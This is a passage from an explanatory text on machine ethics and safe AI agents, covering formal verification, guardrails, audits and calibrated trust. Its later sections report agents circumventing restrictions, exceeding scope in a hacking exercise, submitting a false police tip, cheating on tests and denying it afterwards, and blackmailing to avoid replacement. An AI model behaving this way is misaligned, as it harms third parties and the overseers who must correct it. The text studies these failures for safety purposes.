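Adding up the numbers can give a different result from this procedure. The road has the lowest total, at 6, compared with 7 for the people and 10 for the power lines, so both methods send the aircraft to the road. But if the road were blocked, addition would send the aircraft into the field of people, whereas the ranking would send it to the power lines.

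The ranking also has a drawback, because the agent considers only whether a plan might violate a concern and ignores how severe or likely the violation would be. If the planner labels a plan with "people" because of a one-in-a-million risk, the agent will prefer a plan that is certain to destroy a power line. No amount of lesser damage can outweigh a single more serious concern. Some people would accept this where human life is at stake, but it is harder to defend for concerns lower in the ranking.

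In the second case, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway, an airport worker is standing to the right, and there are only runway lights to the left. The agent turns left and risks damaging the aircraft and the lights. In the third case, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent then breaks the rule by turning left. When the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base.

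### Checking every case

What should engineers prove about such an agent? They can't prove that it always does the right thing, because people disagree about what that is. Dennis and colleagues proved a more modest property: if the agent's chosen plan violates a concern, every other plan it has not yet tried violates something at least as serious. In their notation, with the punctuation simplified, it looks like this:

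□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

The box means "always" and B means "the agent believes". L is a list containing φ and any concerns more serious than φ. In the intruder case, the most serious concern is a collision with another aircraft, so L contains only that concern. The agent may then risk a collision only if it believes that every untried alternative also risks one.

One can check the low-fuel case by hand. Each of the three plans may or may not be available, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. In one of them, no plan is available, so there is nothing to choose. The agent picks the road in the four combinations where it is available, and the power lines in the two where they are available but the road is not. In the last combination, the field with people is the only option, and the agent lands there. Checking all eight combinations proves that the agent lands in the field with people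 only when it has no other option.

A model checker checks every case when there are too many for a person to check. If a decision depends on ten beliefs, each true or false, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The model checker tries all of them, whereas a tester might try the fifty that seem most likely. It also follows events over time, so it covers what happens if the left turn fails and the agent has to choose again.

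Dennis and colleagues ran it on the intruder case. They let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, and let each plan succeed or fail, so the checker explored every order in which the agent might try the plans. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary iMac, and the checker visited 54 states. The researchers called the work preliminary and left open how well it would scale.

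The number of cases can grow very fast. Dennis and Fisher also describe a robot that can intercept a person who is walking towards danger. It ranks the possible interception points by Asimov's three laws, which its designers used as a test code despite their well-known faults. Comparing two points under one law has three possible results: the first is better, the second is better, or neither is. Two points therefore give 3³ = 27 combinations across the three laws. Three points form three pairs, which give up to 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, although some of these contradict one another. Researchers call this growth *state explosion*. Twenty true-or-false beliefs give more than a million combinations, and thirty give over a billion.

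Engineers also have to choose whether to check a model of the system or the program itself. They usually check a simplified model, but it may not match the program. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes checking every execution of the program as exhaustive but typically much slower. The aircraft's proofs were produced this way, which helps to explain why checking 54 states took more than twenty seconds.

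Such a proof can miss an error in the policy itself. In the conference paper's abridged code for the brake failure, the four ranks are in reverse order, so hitting a manned aircraft counts as the least serious outcome. This is presumably a misprint, because the accompanying text has the agent turn left. But an agent with the printed policy would be following it correctly if it carried straight on into the other aircraft. The model checker would catch the mistake only if whoever wrote the property had ranked the concerns correctly without copying the order from the policy.

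### Rules, examples or both

Dennis and colleagues wrote their agent's policy by hand, as did the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues for their *ethical governor* for autonomous weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that the governor is usually credited as the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning. The governor is a separate module that intercepts any command involving lethal force. It collects information about the situation, expresses it in logical form and tests it against prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the command breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise it searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

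A veto makes sense for a weapon, which can always refrain from firing. But an aircraft running out of fuel has to come down somewhere, so Dennis and colleagues let their agent violate an ethical concern when every alternative is at least as bad.

Susan and Michael Anderson's GenEth is a program that derives a general ethical principle from examples. In each example, ethicists say which of two possible actions is better. Each action has a score for each ethically relevant feature, such as harm or respect for autonomy. The program then searches for a principle that fits the ethicists' judgements.

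Suppose a care robot gets no answer from a patient in the bathroom. Using invented scores, going in rates +2 for safety and −2 for privacy, while waiting outside rates −1 for safety and +1 for privacy. Going in is therefore 3 points better for safety and 3 points worse for privacy. If GenEth had learned from earlier cases to prefer an action that is at least 2 points better for safety and no more than 3 points worse for privacy, the robot would go in and could give that comparison as its explanation.

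GenEth is in effect a hybrid, because it learns its principle but stores it as explicit inequalities that people can read. Other systems learn without producing anything readable. Charisi and colleagues mention one that uses *reinforcement learning*, rewarding a program for choosing the more moral of two actions and penalizing it for choosing the other.

The design affects how a system can be verified. Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out that existing methods can verify a system that learns explicit rules, because engineers can check the rules after it learns them. A purely learned system may not be formally verifiable for now, which leaves less formal methods such as testing. But people who write rules by hand have to anticipate each situation, while GenEth can extend the ethicists' judgements to cases that nobody discussed. It can also extend them wrongly, and a proof that the robot follows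 its inequalities would not reveal the error.

Engineers can sometimes restate a numerical design in logic so that a model checker can handle it. Alan Winfield's group built robots with a *consequence engine*, which simulates each possible action, scores the outcome on measures such as how close a person would come to danger, and computes a weighted sum of the scores. To investigate how to verify such a system, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, replaced the weighted scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. The proof covers only the logical version, so somebody still has to show that the robot's original scoring agrees with it.

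### What a proof leaves out

Every proof about the aircraft starts from what the agent believes. If the planner fails to detect a family picnicking in a field and labels it "empty", the agent will land on them and the proof will still be valid. Most machine ethics research has the same limitation. Arkin's group called it "a major assumption" that a weapon could identify its targets accurately in the confusion of war, and their case studies supplied the relevant information in advance. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) surveyed about 50 systems and found that only 27% processed their input automatically. In most of the others, a person had to prepare the facts before the machine could reason about them.

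The smart home went wrong even though its beliefs were correct. Its controller followed the principle of double effect, from Catholic theology. Under this principle, an action with both good and bad effects can be acceptable, but a bad effect must never be the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. When a fire started in the dark, people needed the lights on to see their way out. The principle forbade turning them on, because having the lights on counted as a bad effect and was the means to a good one, people's safety.

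The designers could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further result of having the lights on, so that it is no longer a step towards evacuation. They tell the story to answer people who think that an explicit ethical system is correct once its stakeholders have approved it. Most stakeholders would have approved this one, since every line looks sensible. Dennis and Fisher therefore want engineers to check both that the program follows its ethical theory and that it does the obviously right thing in particular scenarios, such as evacuating in any fire, by day or night.

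Norms also lose content when engineers translate them into logic. Charisi and colleagues observe that a program can implement an abstract guideline only in a reduced form, preferably one with a single clear interpretation. Townsend and colleagues give examples of what dignity requires in a care home, such as addressing people by their preferred titles and letting them make their own tea if they want to. A robot could do everything on such a list and still treat someone with contempt. The care robot uses assent as a proxy for autonomy, so a confused user who says "yes" to everything counts as autonomous. Engineers can prove that the robot obtained assent, but this does not prove that the person really had a choice.

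Most researchers have not reached the point where these limits apply. Over half of the papers surveyed by Tolmeijer et al., whose survey predates language-model agents, had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a worked scenario. The rest used tests or formal proofs in about equal numbers, so fewer than a quarter of the papers included a formal proof.

### Why language-model agents resist proof

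The model checker can read the aircraft agent's beliefs and plans because programmers wrote them in a logical language. A language model instead computes its next action from billions of numerical weights, and nobody knows how to identify the part that represents a belief such as "the new contract is not active yet" reliably enough for a proof. The model may also choose differently when given the same input twice.

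The phone assistant is also harder to verify because it reads free text. Ten true-or-false beliefs allow only 1,024 combinations, but if the assistant's vocabulary has 50,000 word fragments, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible messages of just ten fragments, which is too many for any computer to try. A proof can cover infinitely many cases without trying each one, but it needs some regular structure to reason about, and so far nobody has found enough of it in large language models. Even with a perfect proof technique, engineers would still need a formal definition of "misleading" that covers everything someone might write to a phone company.

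One response is to prevent the language model from making the final decision. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends that symbolic components make a system's top-level choices, so that engineers can verify them. A language model could then propose several ways to switch contracts, and a small symbolic agent could choose among them using a ranked policy. The uncrewed aircraft already works this way, because its planner is a separate component that the proofs do not cover. Both designs share a weakness, because something has to label each plan with the concerns it might violate. If the language model does the labelling, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of its labels.

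### Checking actions as they happen

Engineers can also check each action just before the agent carries it out. Calinescu and colleagues turn their SLEEC rules into *guardrails*, which monitor what the agent perceives and decides, and constrain its actions whenever a rule applies. The guardrails are separate from the rest of the agent, so engineers can change a rule without retraining it. Their example is a robot, but the idea suits language-model agents well because a guardrail does not depend on how the agent reached its decision. For the phone assistant it might work as follows:

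1. The model asks to use the tool that cancels contracts.
2. The guardrail holds the request and looks up whether the new contract is active.
3. If it is, the guardrail passes the request on. If not, it blocks the request and tells the model why.

This rule holds for all 10⁴⁷ messages, and for longer ones, as long as the assistant has no other way to cancel a contract. Engineers only have to verify the guardrail, which is a short program with one fact to check, and don't need to understand the language model.

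Other rules are much harder to enforce with a guardrail. It can compare any price the assistant quotes with the search results and so catch an invented offer of £12 a month, but it would miss "I've seen better deals elsewhere", which may be just as false. A second language model could judge whether a message is misleading, but then the guardrail would contain the kind of component that engineers could not verify in the first place.

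Guardrails are also better at stopping actions than at starting them. The smoke rule requires the robot to call for help, and vetoing other actions does not make it call. Dennis and Fisher noted in 2018 that most ethical reasoners could only veto or rank what the underlying system proposed, and that several of their designers saw a need for systems that could suggest alternatives. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) proposes checks for agents written in logic. These checks run at intervals and can trigger a repair, such as replacing a faulty component, when a property fails. Costantini argues for run-time checks mainly because an agent that learns, or that meets new agents after its release, may end up in situations that nobody could have checked beforehand. This argument applies at least as strongly to language-model agents.

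Such checks have to be quick. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that model checkers could not keep up with changing surroundings in real time. A guardrail avoids this problem by checking only the current action and perhaps a record of earlier ones, so it cannot assess where the agent's plan is leading.

The guardrail also has to match the rule. Calinescu and colleagues say that theirs prevents the care robot from calling emergency support after a fall unless the user assents or a more urgent rule applies. This description omits the condition about responsiveness that they had just added. A guardrail built from it would again stop the robot from calling for help when the user is unconscious. The wording is probably just loose, but an engineer could easily make the same mistake in code. They do list tracing abstract rules through to low-level actions among the open challenges.

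Tests can help engineers find such slips. Mirani and colleagues generate tests automatically from the rules, and they generated thirteen from their revised window example. Each test specifies a sequence of inputs and whether the result should satisfy or violate a requirement, so in principle engineers could run the same tests on a language-model agent. Passing all thirteen would be evidence that the agent behaves well, but not proof.

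Language models can now write proofs about software, and a separate program, called a proof checker, can test whether each step is valid. This should make it easier to verify guardrails, payment tools and the other ordinary software around an agent, which is useful because a guardrail with a memory error may protect nobody. These proofs can show, for example, that a program cannot crash in a certain way, but they do not establish that an agent using the code will be honest with a phone company. The agent could also instruct a secure payment tool to pay for the wrong contract, and the tool would do so.

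### Proofs and audits

An auditor could also test the phone assistant in the same way as the loan scorer. Suppose the auditor examines 10,000 randomly chosen switches and finds no case in which the assistant cancelled too early. By a standard statistical rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of early cancellations is below about 3 in 10,000. If the assistant makes a million switches a year, nearly 300 customers could still lose their phone service. A verified guardrail prevents all such losses, provided that its information about the new contract is correct.

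The audit doesn't need that proviso. If a phone company's records wrongly show new contracts as active, the guardrail will let the cancellations through and the proof won't reveal the error, but an auditor who checks what happened to customers will find people without service.

Audits are also better suited to assessing fairness. A guardrail that examines one action at a time can't detect that older customers are getting worse deals, because the pattern isn't visible in any single switch. Fairness is usually the most important question for the loan scorer, which is one reason applied AI ethics relies heavily on audits and little on proofs.

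For an agent, the two methods can share evidence. A guardrail can record every action it blocks. If the assistant tried to cancel too early 400 times last month and the guardrail stopped it each time, an audit of customers' contracts would show nothing unusual, but the guardrail's record would show that only one check had kept those customers from losing phone service.

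## Safe behaviour in open environments

Someone foresaw that the phone assistant might cancel too early, so a guardrail can prevent that mistake. But the assistant works in an *open environment*, which its designers do not control and whose situations they cannot list in advance. Websites change without notice, strangers write the pages, and a form that looks like any other may go to the police. The assistant has to behave well even in situations nobody has written a rule for.

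### What safe behaviour means

An agent behaves safely if it does its task without harmful side effects, without exceeding its authority, and while remaining open to correction.

The phone assistant would cause a harmful side effect if it found its user an excellent contract but lost the number they had used for twenty years. It would exceed its authority if it also switched their broadband, or if it got a discount by signing in to a relative's account. The user could have authorised the broadband switch, but only the relative could have authorised the use of their account. An agent's authority therefore depends on both what its principal has permitted and what the principal is entitled to permit.

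Remaining open to correction means the user can pause, redirect or stop the assistant and find out what it has done. An assistant that stops as soon as it is told to but conceals a mistaken payment does not meet this condition, because the user doesn't know there is anything to correct.

The definition includes doing the task because an assistant that never did anything would be harmless but useless. When there is no permitted way to do the task, the safe course is to stop and tell the user.

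Safe behaviour differs from accuracy. The assistant could correctly identify the cheapest contract and still cancel the old one too early, while an assistant that misread a tariff but waited for approval might do no harm. Safe behaviour also differs from security, which concerns attackers, such as someone who hides text in a web page telling the assistant to buy something. An agent can resist attackers and still behave badly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in tests by the security startup Gray Swan, although they cheated on tasks more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

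Compliance means following the applicable laws and written instructions. It covers only what someone thought to write down. In July 2026, for example, an agent sent the police a false tip about a murder without breaking any specific ban in its instructions.

### How agents go wrong

An agent can fail by meeting only the literal terms of its goal. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several software teams. Faisal reports that it did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and that it finished without filing a report.

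An agent can also miss context that nobody stated. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, an assistant sent a confidential legal brief outside the in-house team.

An agent may also treat a restriction as a problem to solve, whereas a person who finds a door locked usually infers that someone doesn't want them to go in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this "persistence". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's description of a model that "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, a model helping a researcher with a statistics project queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Training may encourage this, because developers often reward models for reaching the desired result, and a model that stops halfway earns no reward.

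These failures need different remedies. A better statement of the goal would help the agent that deleted the file, and more background would help the one that circulated the brief. Neither would do much to stop an agent from working around restrictions, since it already had the information it needed from the restriction itself.

Users' complaints suggest that agents often do too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. "Overeagerness" appears in 43.4% of them, destructive actions in 17.2%, unauthorised access in 6.6% and reward hacking in 6.0%. Nobody has verified the reports, and annoyed users are more likely to post. Users may also fail to notice reward hacking, because successful cheating produces results that look right.

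### When should an agent ask first?

Many of these mistakes would not happen if the agent asked before acting, but an assistant that asks about everything is a nuisance. Suppose that an action has probability *p* of being a mistake, that the mistake would do harm *H*, and that asking costs *c* in time and attention. If the agent acts without asking, the expected harm is *pH*. If it asks, and the user catches any mistake, the cost is *c*. So the agent should ask when

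pH > c.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the assistant has chosen the wrong contract for the user. Leaving it would cost £300, and answering a question takes £1 worth of the user's time. Then *pH* is 0.02 × £300 = £6, which is more than the £1, so the assistant should ask. When it is only choosing which comparison site to open first, it may have a 20% chance of choosing badly, but the harm is a penny's worth of wasted effort, so it should proceed without asking.

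By the same inequality, the assistant should ask whenever *p*, the chance that it is making a mistake, is greater than *c/H*, which is £1/£300, or about 0.33%. When a mistake would cost £300, the assistant would therefore have to be right about 99.7% of the time before it should act without asking.

Whether the assistant should ask first depends largely on whether the mistake can be undone. If the user can leave the new contract for free within two weeks, *H* falls from £300 to perhaps £10 for the inconvenience. The expected harm is then 20p, so the assistant can sign without asking. But if cancelling the old contract could permanently lose a phone number worth £2,000 to the user, even a 0.1% risk gives an expected harm of £2, and the assistant should ask. The assistant might therefore sign contracts by itself but never cancel one without approval.

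Irreversible harms are also hard to estimate, and relying on a typical figure can be badly misleading. If a harm is equally likely to be £100 or £10,000, its expected size is £5,050, so an agent that assumed £100 would ask far too rarely. Only 3.4% of the user reports described irreversible or critical harm, but these would account for about 90% of the total cost if, to use invented figures, a minor incident cost £5, a significant one £100 and a severe one £5,000.

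Repeated requests for approval protect users less because people stop reading them. Suppose switching contracts takes 20 actions. Cancelling the old contract has an expected harm of £6, and the other 19 actions have an expected harm of 10p each. A user who gets one question reads it properly and catches any mistake, while a user who gets 20 starts to click "yes" automatically and catches only half of the mistakes.

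| Policy | Cost of asking | Expected harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | £0 | £7.90 | £7.90 |
| Ask about all 20 actions | £20 | £3.95 | £23.95 |
| Ask only before cancelling | £1 | £1.90 | £2.90 |

With these numbers, asking about every action is three times as bad as never asking. It also leaves £3 of expected harm from the cancellation, the only action that was worth the user's attention.

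The rule's main weakness is that the agent has to estimate *p* itself, and it can miss relevant context without detecting the omission. If it puts the risk of a £300 mistake at 0.1% when the real figure is 5%, it calculates an expected harm of 30p and goes ahead, although the true expected harm is £15. This is a good reason for people to decide in advance which actions always need approval, and to enforce that with run-time checks, whatever the agent estimates.

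The rule also does not establish that an action is permissible. Asking the user can correct a mistake about what the user wants, but the user's approval would not make it acceptable to use a relative's account. The harm *H* should also include harm to other people, who are not asked. In an emergency, the harm done by waiting counts against asking, which is why the care robot may not wait indefinitely for an injured person's assent.

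When an agent has nobody to ask, for instance because it is running overnight, it can still leave the action undone. This does no harm if nobody needs the action.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Claude Haiku 4.5 was in that position on 18 July 2026, during an automated test run by Anthropic. The model invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not ban submitting forms.

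One of the pages was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny, the model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, so it did little harm, but this was not due to anything the agent did. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September and told the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

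Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone for some purpose. That is plausible, and it makes this a failure to understand context, like the legal brief, rather than a case of persistence, since the model had no obstacle to get past. It filled in a murder tip form as if it were a routine form. Adding forms to the list of banned actions would prevent a repeat, but the list would still have other gaps.

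Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts this incident in one of four categories. The others are exploiting a flaw in the software on a server, getting around a fee or access control to reach data, and evading the limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

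Anthropic's account describes behaviour it noticed in its own tests and internal use, so it shows that such behaviour happens but not how often. The false tip went unnoticed for two months, which suggests that Anthropic may have missed other cases. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

A more serious incident occurred while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict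 hacking were off. Because these conditions were unusual, the 21% rate would be a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves for ordinary users.

The model may have thought that everything it could reach was part of the simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation on an earlier set of security incidents by editing the record of events to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. In those incidents, the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, though they sometimes tried to stop the task. A test of whether they pursued their assigned goal would therefore have found nothing wrong.

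Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is probably true of the most serious cases. But the researcher with the statistics project had not asked for a cyberattack either, and the model still worked around a restriction, though with much less serious results.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal adds that the scenarios covered 11 environments and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

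| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance. The differences among models near the top are less certain, since the range for Opus 5.5, presumably a 95% interval, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and pays for its public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them, although it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

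AISI has also found cheating, which it defines as any action outside the scope of the task, or explicitly banned by the rules, that an agent uses as a shortcut to its goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs for each model. When the testers asked the models about it afterwards, most would not admit to having done anything wrong. For an agent's principal, this may be worse than the cheating, because it makes the agent harder to correct.

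Telling agents not to cheat can reduce cheating, but it doesn't always prevent it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs individually. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but honestly solved only 26.1%. The strictest instructions, which listed the banned behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

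That is a large improvement for a few sentences of text. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the stricter instructions than without them. The kind of cheating also changed, with fewer agents looking up the answers online and more searching for them in the systems that ran the test. One would expect this from an agent that assumes a ban on one route leaves the others open.

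The measured rate of cheating also depends on who measures it. Kouremetis mentions that NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In Kouremetis's own experiment, 15.4% of all runs without a warning passed by cheating, about fifty times NIST's rate. The models and test conditions differed, so the gap doesn't show how much cheating NIST may have missed. But NIST itself warns that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

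### Training agents to behave well

If instructions are not enough, developers can try to train better conduct into the model. They had good reason to try after tests in 2025, in which Anthropic put models in a simulated company and had them discover a plan to replace them. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios tested. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

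*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to stop this behaviour. The most obvious way, training on scenarios like those in the test, improved scores on that test but not the results of separate audits. The model had apparently learned how to behave in that sort of scenario and not much else.

Training the model to advise *people* on ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the model's misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training the model on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training it on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

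One possible explanation is that a model can pass a narrow set of tests by learning what not to do in them, but needs some grasp of the reasons to give good advice on varied problems. Another is that the advice training covered a wider range of situations.

Such successes may be unusual. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training (training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend) "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training does carry over to new situations, as Kutasov and colleagues showed, but Lindsey's account suggests that developers should not expect this.

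Bad behaviour can also carry over. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A developer who carelessly rewards shortcuts on coding exercises may therefore also be training the model to misbehave in more serious ways.

Fixing an agent's known failures does not show that it has no others. Writers on Anthropic's alignment blog report substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they also describe agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. After its October disclosures, Anthropic acknowledged that alignment training alone was not sufficient, at least in the short term.

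### Situations nobody has tested

A bank can estimate its loan scorer's error rate by running it on thousands of past applicants and comparing the predictions with what happened. The error rate should be about the same for next year's applicants if they resemble last year's. Gray Swan's scenarios cannot support a similar prediction because researchers wrote them, and there is no complete list of the tasks people give to agents from which to draw a random sample. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate on real jobs may therefore differ from the 0.8% measured in the scenarios.

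Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of everything agents do, perfect behaviour in all of them would justify 95% confidence only that an agent misbehaves in fewer than about 11% of situations. An agent that misbehaved in 11% of situations would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 25 (0.89^25 ≈ 0.05). Running each scenario a thousand times would not lower the 11% figure, because it would only measure behaviour in the same 25 situations more precisely.

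An average score can also hide which scenarios are dangerous. An agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario has the same score as one that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. Someone whose work resembles that one scenario would badly underestimate the risk if they relied on the 4% average. A bank's average error rate can similarly hide a much higher rate for one group of applicants, but the bank can break its figures down by group, whereas nobody knows the right way to group an agent's tasks.

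A language model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, which a loan scorer can't. One way to check whether it has noticed is to read the reasoning it writes out before acting. Lindsey reports that this is becoming less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team is now working on methods that inspect the model's internal activity directly.

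Applications and agents can both be tested, though testing can be difficult for either. A loan scorer built on data from good years can fail badly in a recession. But its mistakes are limited to wrong approvals and wrong refusals, whereas an agent on an unfamiliar web page may do something nobody considered, within the limits set by its permissions and the security of the systems around it.

Behavioural tests are still useful. They allow fair comparisons between models on the same tasks, and a high cheating rate is a good reason not to give an agent access to a bank account. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that cheating when little is at stake suggests worse problems when the stakes are higher. A low rate is weaker evidence that an agent can be trusted, because an agent that is honest about tidying files has not yet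 faced a situation where honesty would mean giving up an important goal. The most informative results come from tests that differ from the training, such as the separate audits that Kutasov and colleagues used.

Anthropic's response to the October incidents has the same problem. It built tools that blocked every case it had described, but testing them on those cases doesn't show whether they would block others. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. This protects outside websites even from unforeseen mistakes, but only if the containment holds, and containment failed for OpenAI's agents in July. Switching off access is also little use for the phone assistant, which needs the internet to switch anyone's contract.

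## Trust and trustworthiness

The phone assistant needs live internet access to do its job, so its user has to decide how far to rely on it with far less evidence than a testing company has. *Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a system. *Trustworthiness* consists of the qualities that justify relying on it. A system can have one without the other. Millions of people may use a charming agent that loses their phone numbers, and nobody may use a careful agent with an ugly interface. At the 2019 Dagstuhl seminar, the computer scientist Kerstin Eder described trust as subjective and said people can gain, lose and regain it. But Fisher and colleagues record her view that a system's trustworthiness "should be demonstrable".

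Trust is *calibrated* when it matches trustworthiness. People may sign contracts they should have read if they trust the assistant too much, or redo work it has already done correctly if they trust it too little.

### Why one level of trust misleads

Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on routine purchases, such as printer ink, and 70% of the time on contract terms, such as the price of calls abroad on a phone plan. Over a year, a user gives it 80 purchases and 20 contracts. It gets 4 purchases and 6 contracts wrong, so it is right 90% of the time overall. A user who trusts it to be right 90% of the time seems perfectly calibrated.

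Now suppose a wrong purchase costs £15 and a wrong contract costs £300. Checking a purchase takes £1 worth of the user's time, and reading a contract properly takes £40 worth.

| | Cost of checking one | Expected loss if the user assumes 10% errors | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | £1 | £1.50 | £0.75 |
| Contract | £40 | £30 | £90 |

Going by the overall figure, the user checks every purchase and reads none of the contracts. Assuming that a check catches every mistake, this costs £80 in time and £1,800 in mistakes over the year. Reading the contracts instead of checking the purchases would cost £800 in time and £60 in mistakes, less than half as much in total.

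The 90% also depends on what the user asks for. If the user is pleased with the purchases and starts to delegate mostly contracts, the assistant will be right less often even though it has not changed.

People also tend to misjudge which abilities go together. A working group at the 2019 seminar noted that because humans learn basic skills before advanced ones, they find it hard to imagine a robot that has an advanced skill but lacks the basic ones. But Sifakis reports that AI driving systems do not reliably follow this pattern, and that one able to get through a complex intersection may fail in a simpler situation. Similarly, a user who has watched the assistant sort out a complicated bill may wrongly assume it knows that people want to keep their phone numbers.

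### Competence and good will

Three speakers at the 2019 seminar divided trust in different ways. The psychologist Bertram Malle distinguished *capacity trust*, the belief that an agent is capable and reliable, from *moral trust*, the belief that it is sincere and ethical. Kai Spiekermann distinguished trust in someone's reliability from trust in their commitment. The philosopher Andreas Matthias distinguished trust in a process from trust that a robot shares one's values. At the 2024 seminar, according to Belle and colleagues, Michael Fisher asked whether the system itself works and whether it is working for our benefit.

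| Distinction | Loan scorer | Phone assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Malle: capacity or moral trust | The bank can trust its capacity, but a number is neither sincere nor insincere | It may be good at finding contracts and still mislead the user about why it chose one |
| Spiekermann: reliability or commitment | An applicant whom it wrongly rejects may feel betrayed by the bank, but hardly by the score | The user may feel betrayed if it picked a worse deal to earn commission |
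| Matthias: process or values | An audit can support trust in the process, and nobody expects the score to share an applicant's values | Tests can support trust in the process, but "better" depends on what this user values |
| Fisher: does it work, and for our benefit? | It works if it predicts repayment, mainly for the bank's benefit | It works if the switch goes through, but someone else may benefit more than the user |

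All four distinctions separate competence from something like good will, but they are not interchangeable. Malle's distinction concerns what people perceive, and Malle presented evidence that ordinary people distinguish these aspects of trust, along with a questionnaire for measuring them. Separating sincerity from ethics is useful because an assistant that tells its user it invented a rival offer is sincere towards the user but has still cheated the phone company.

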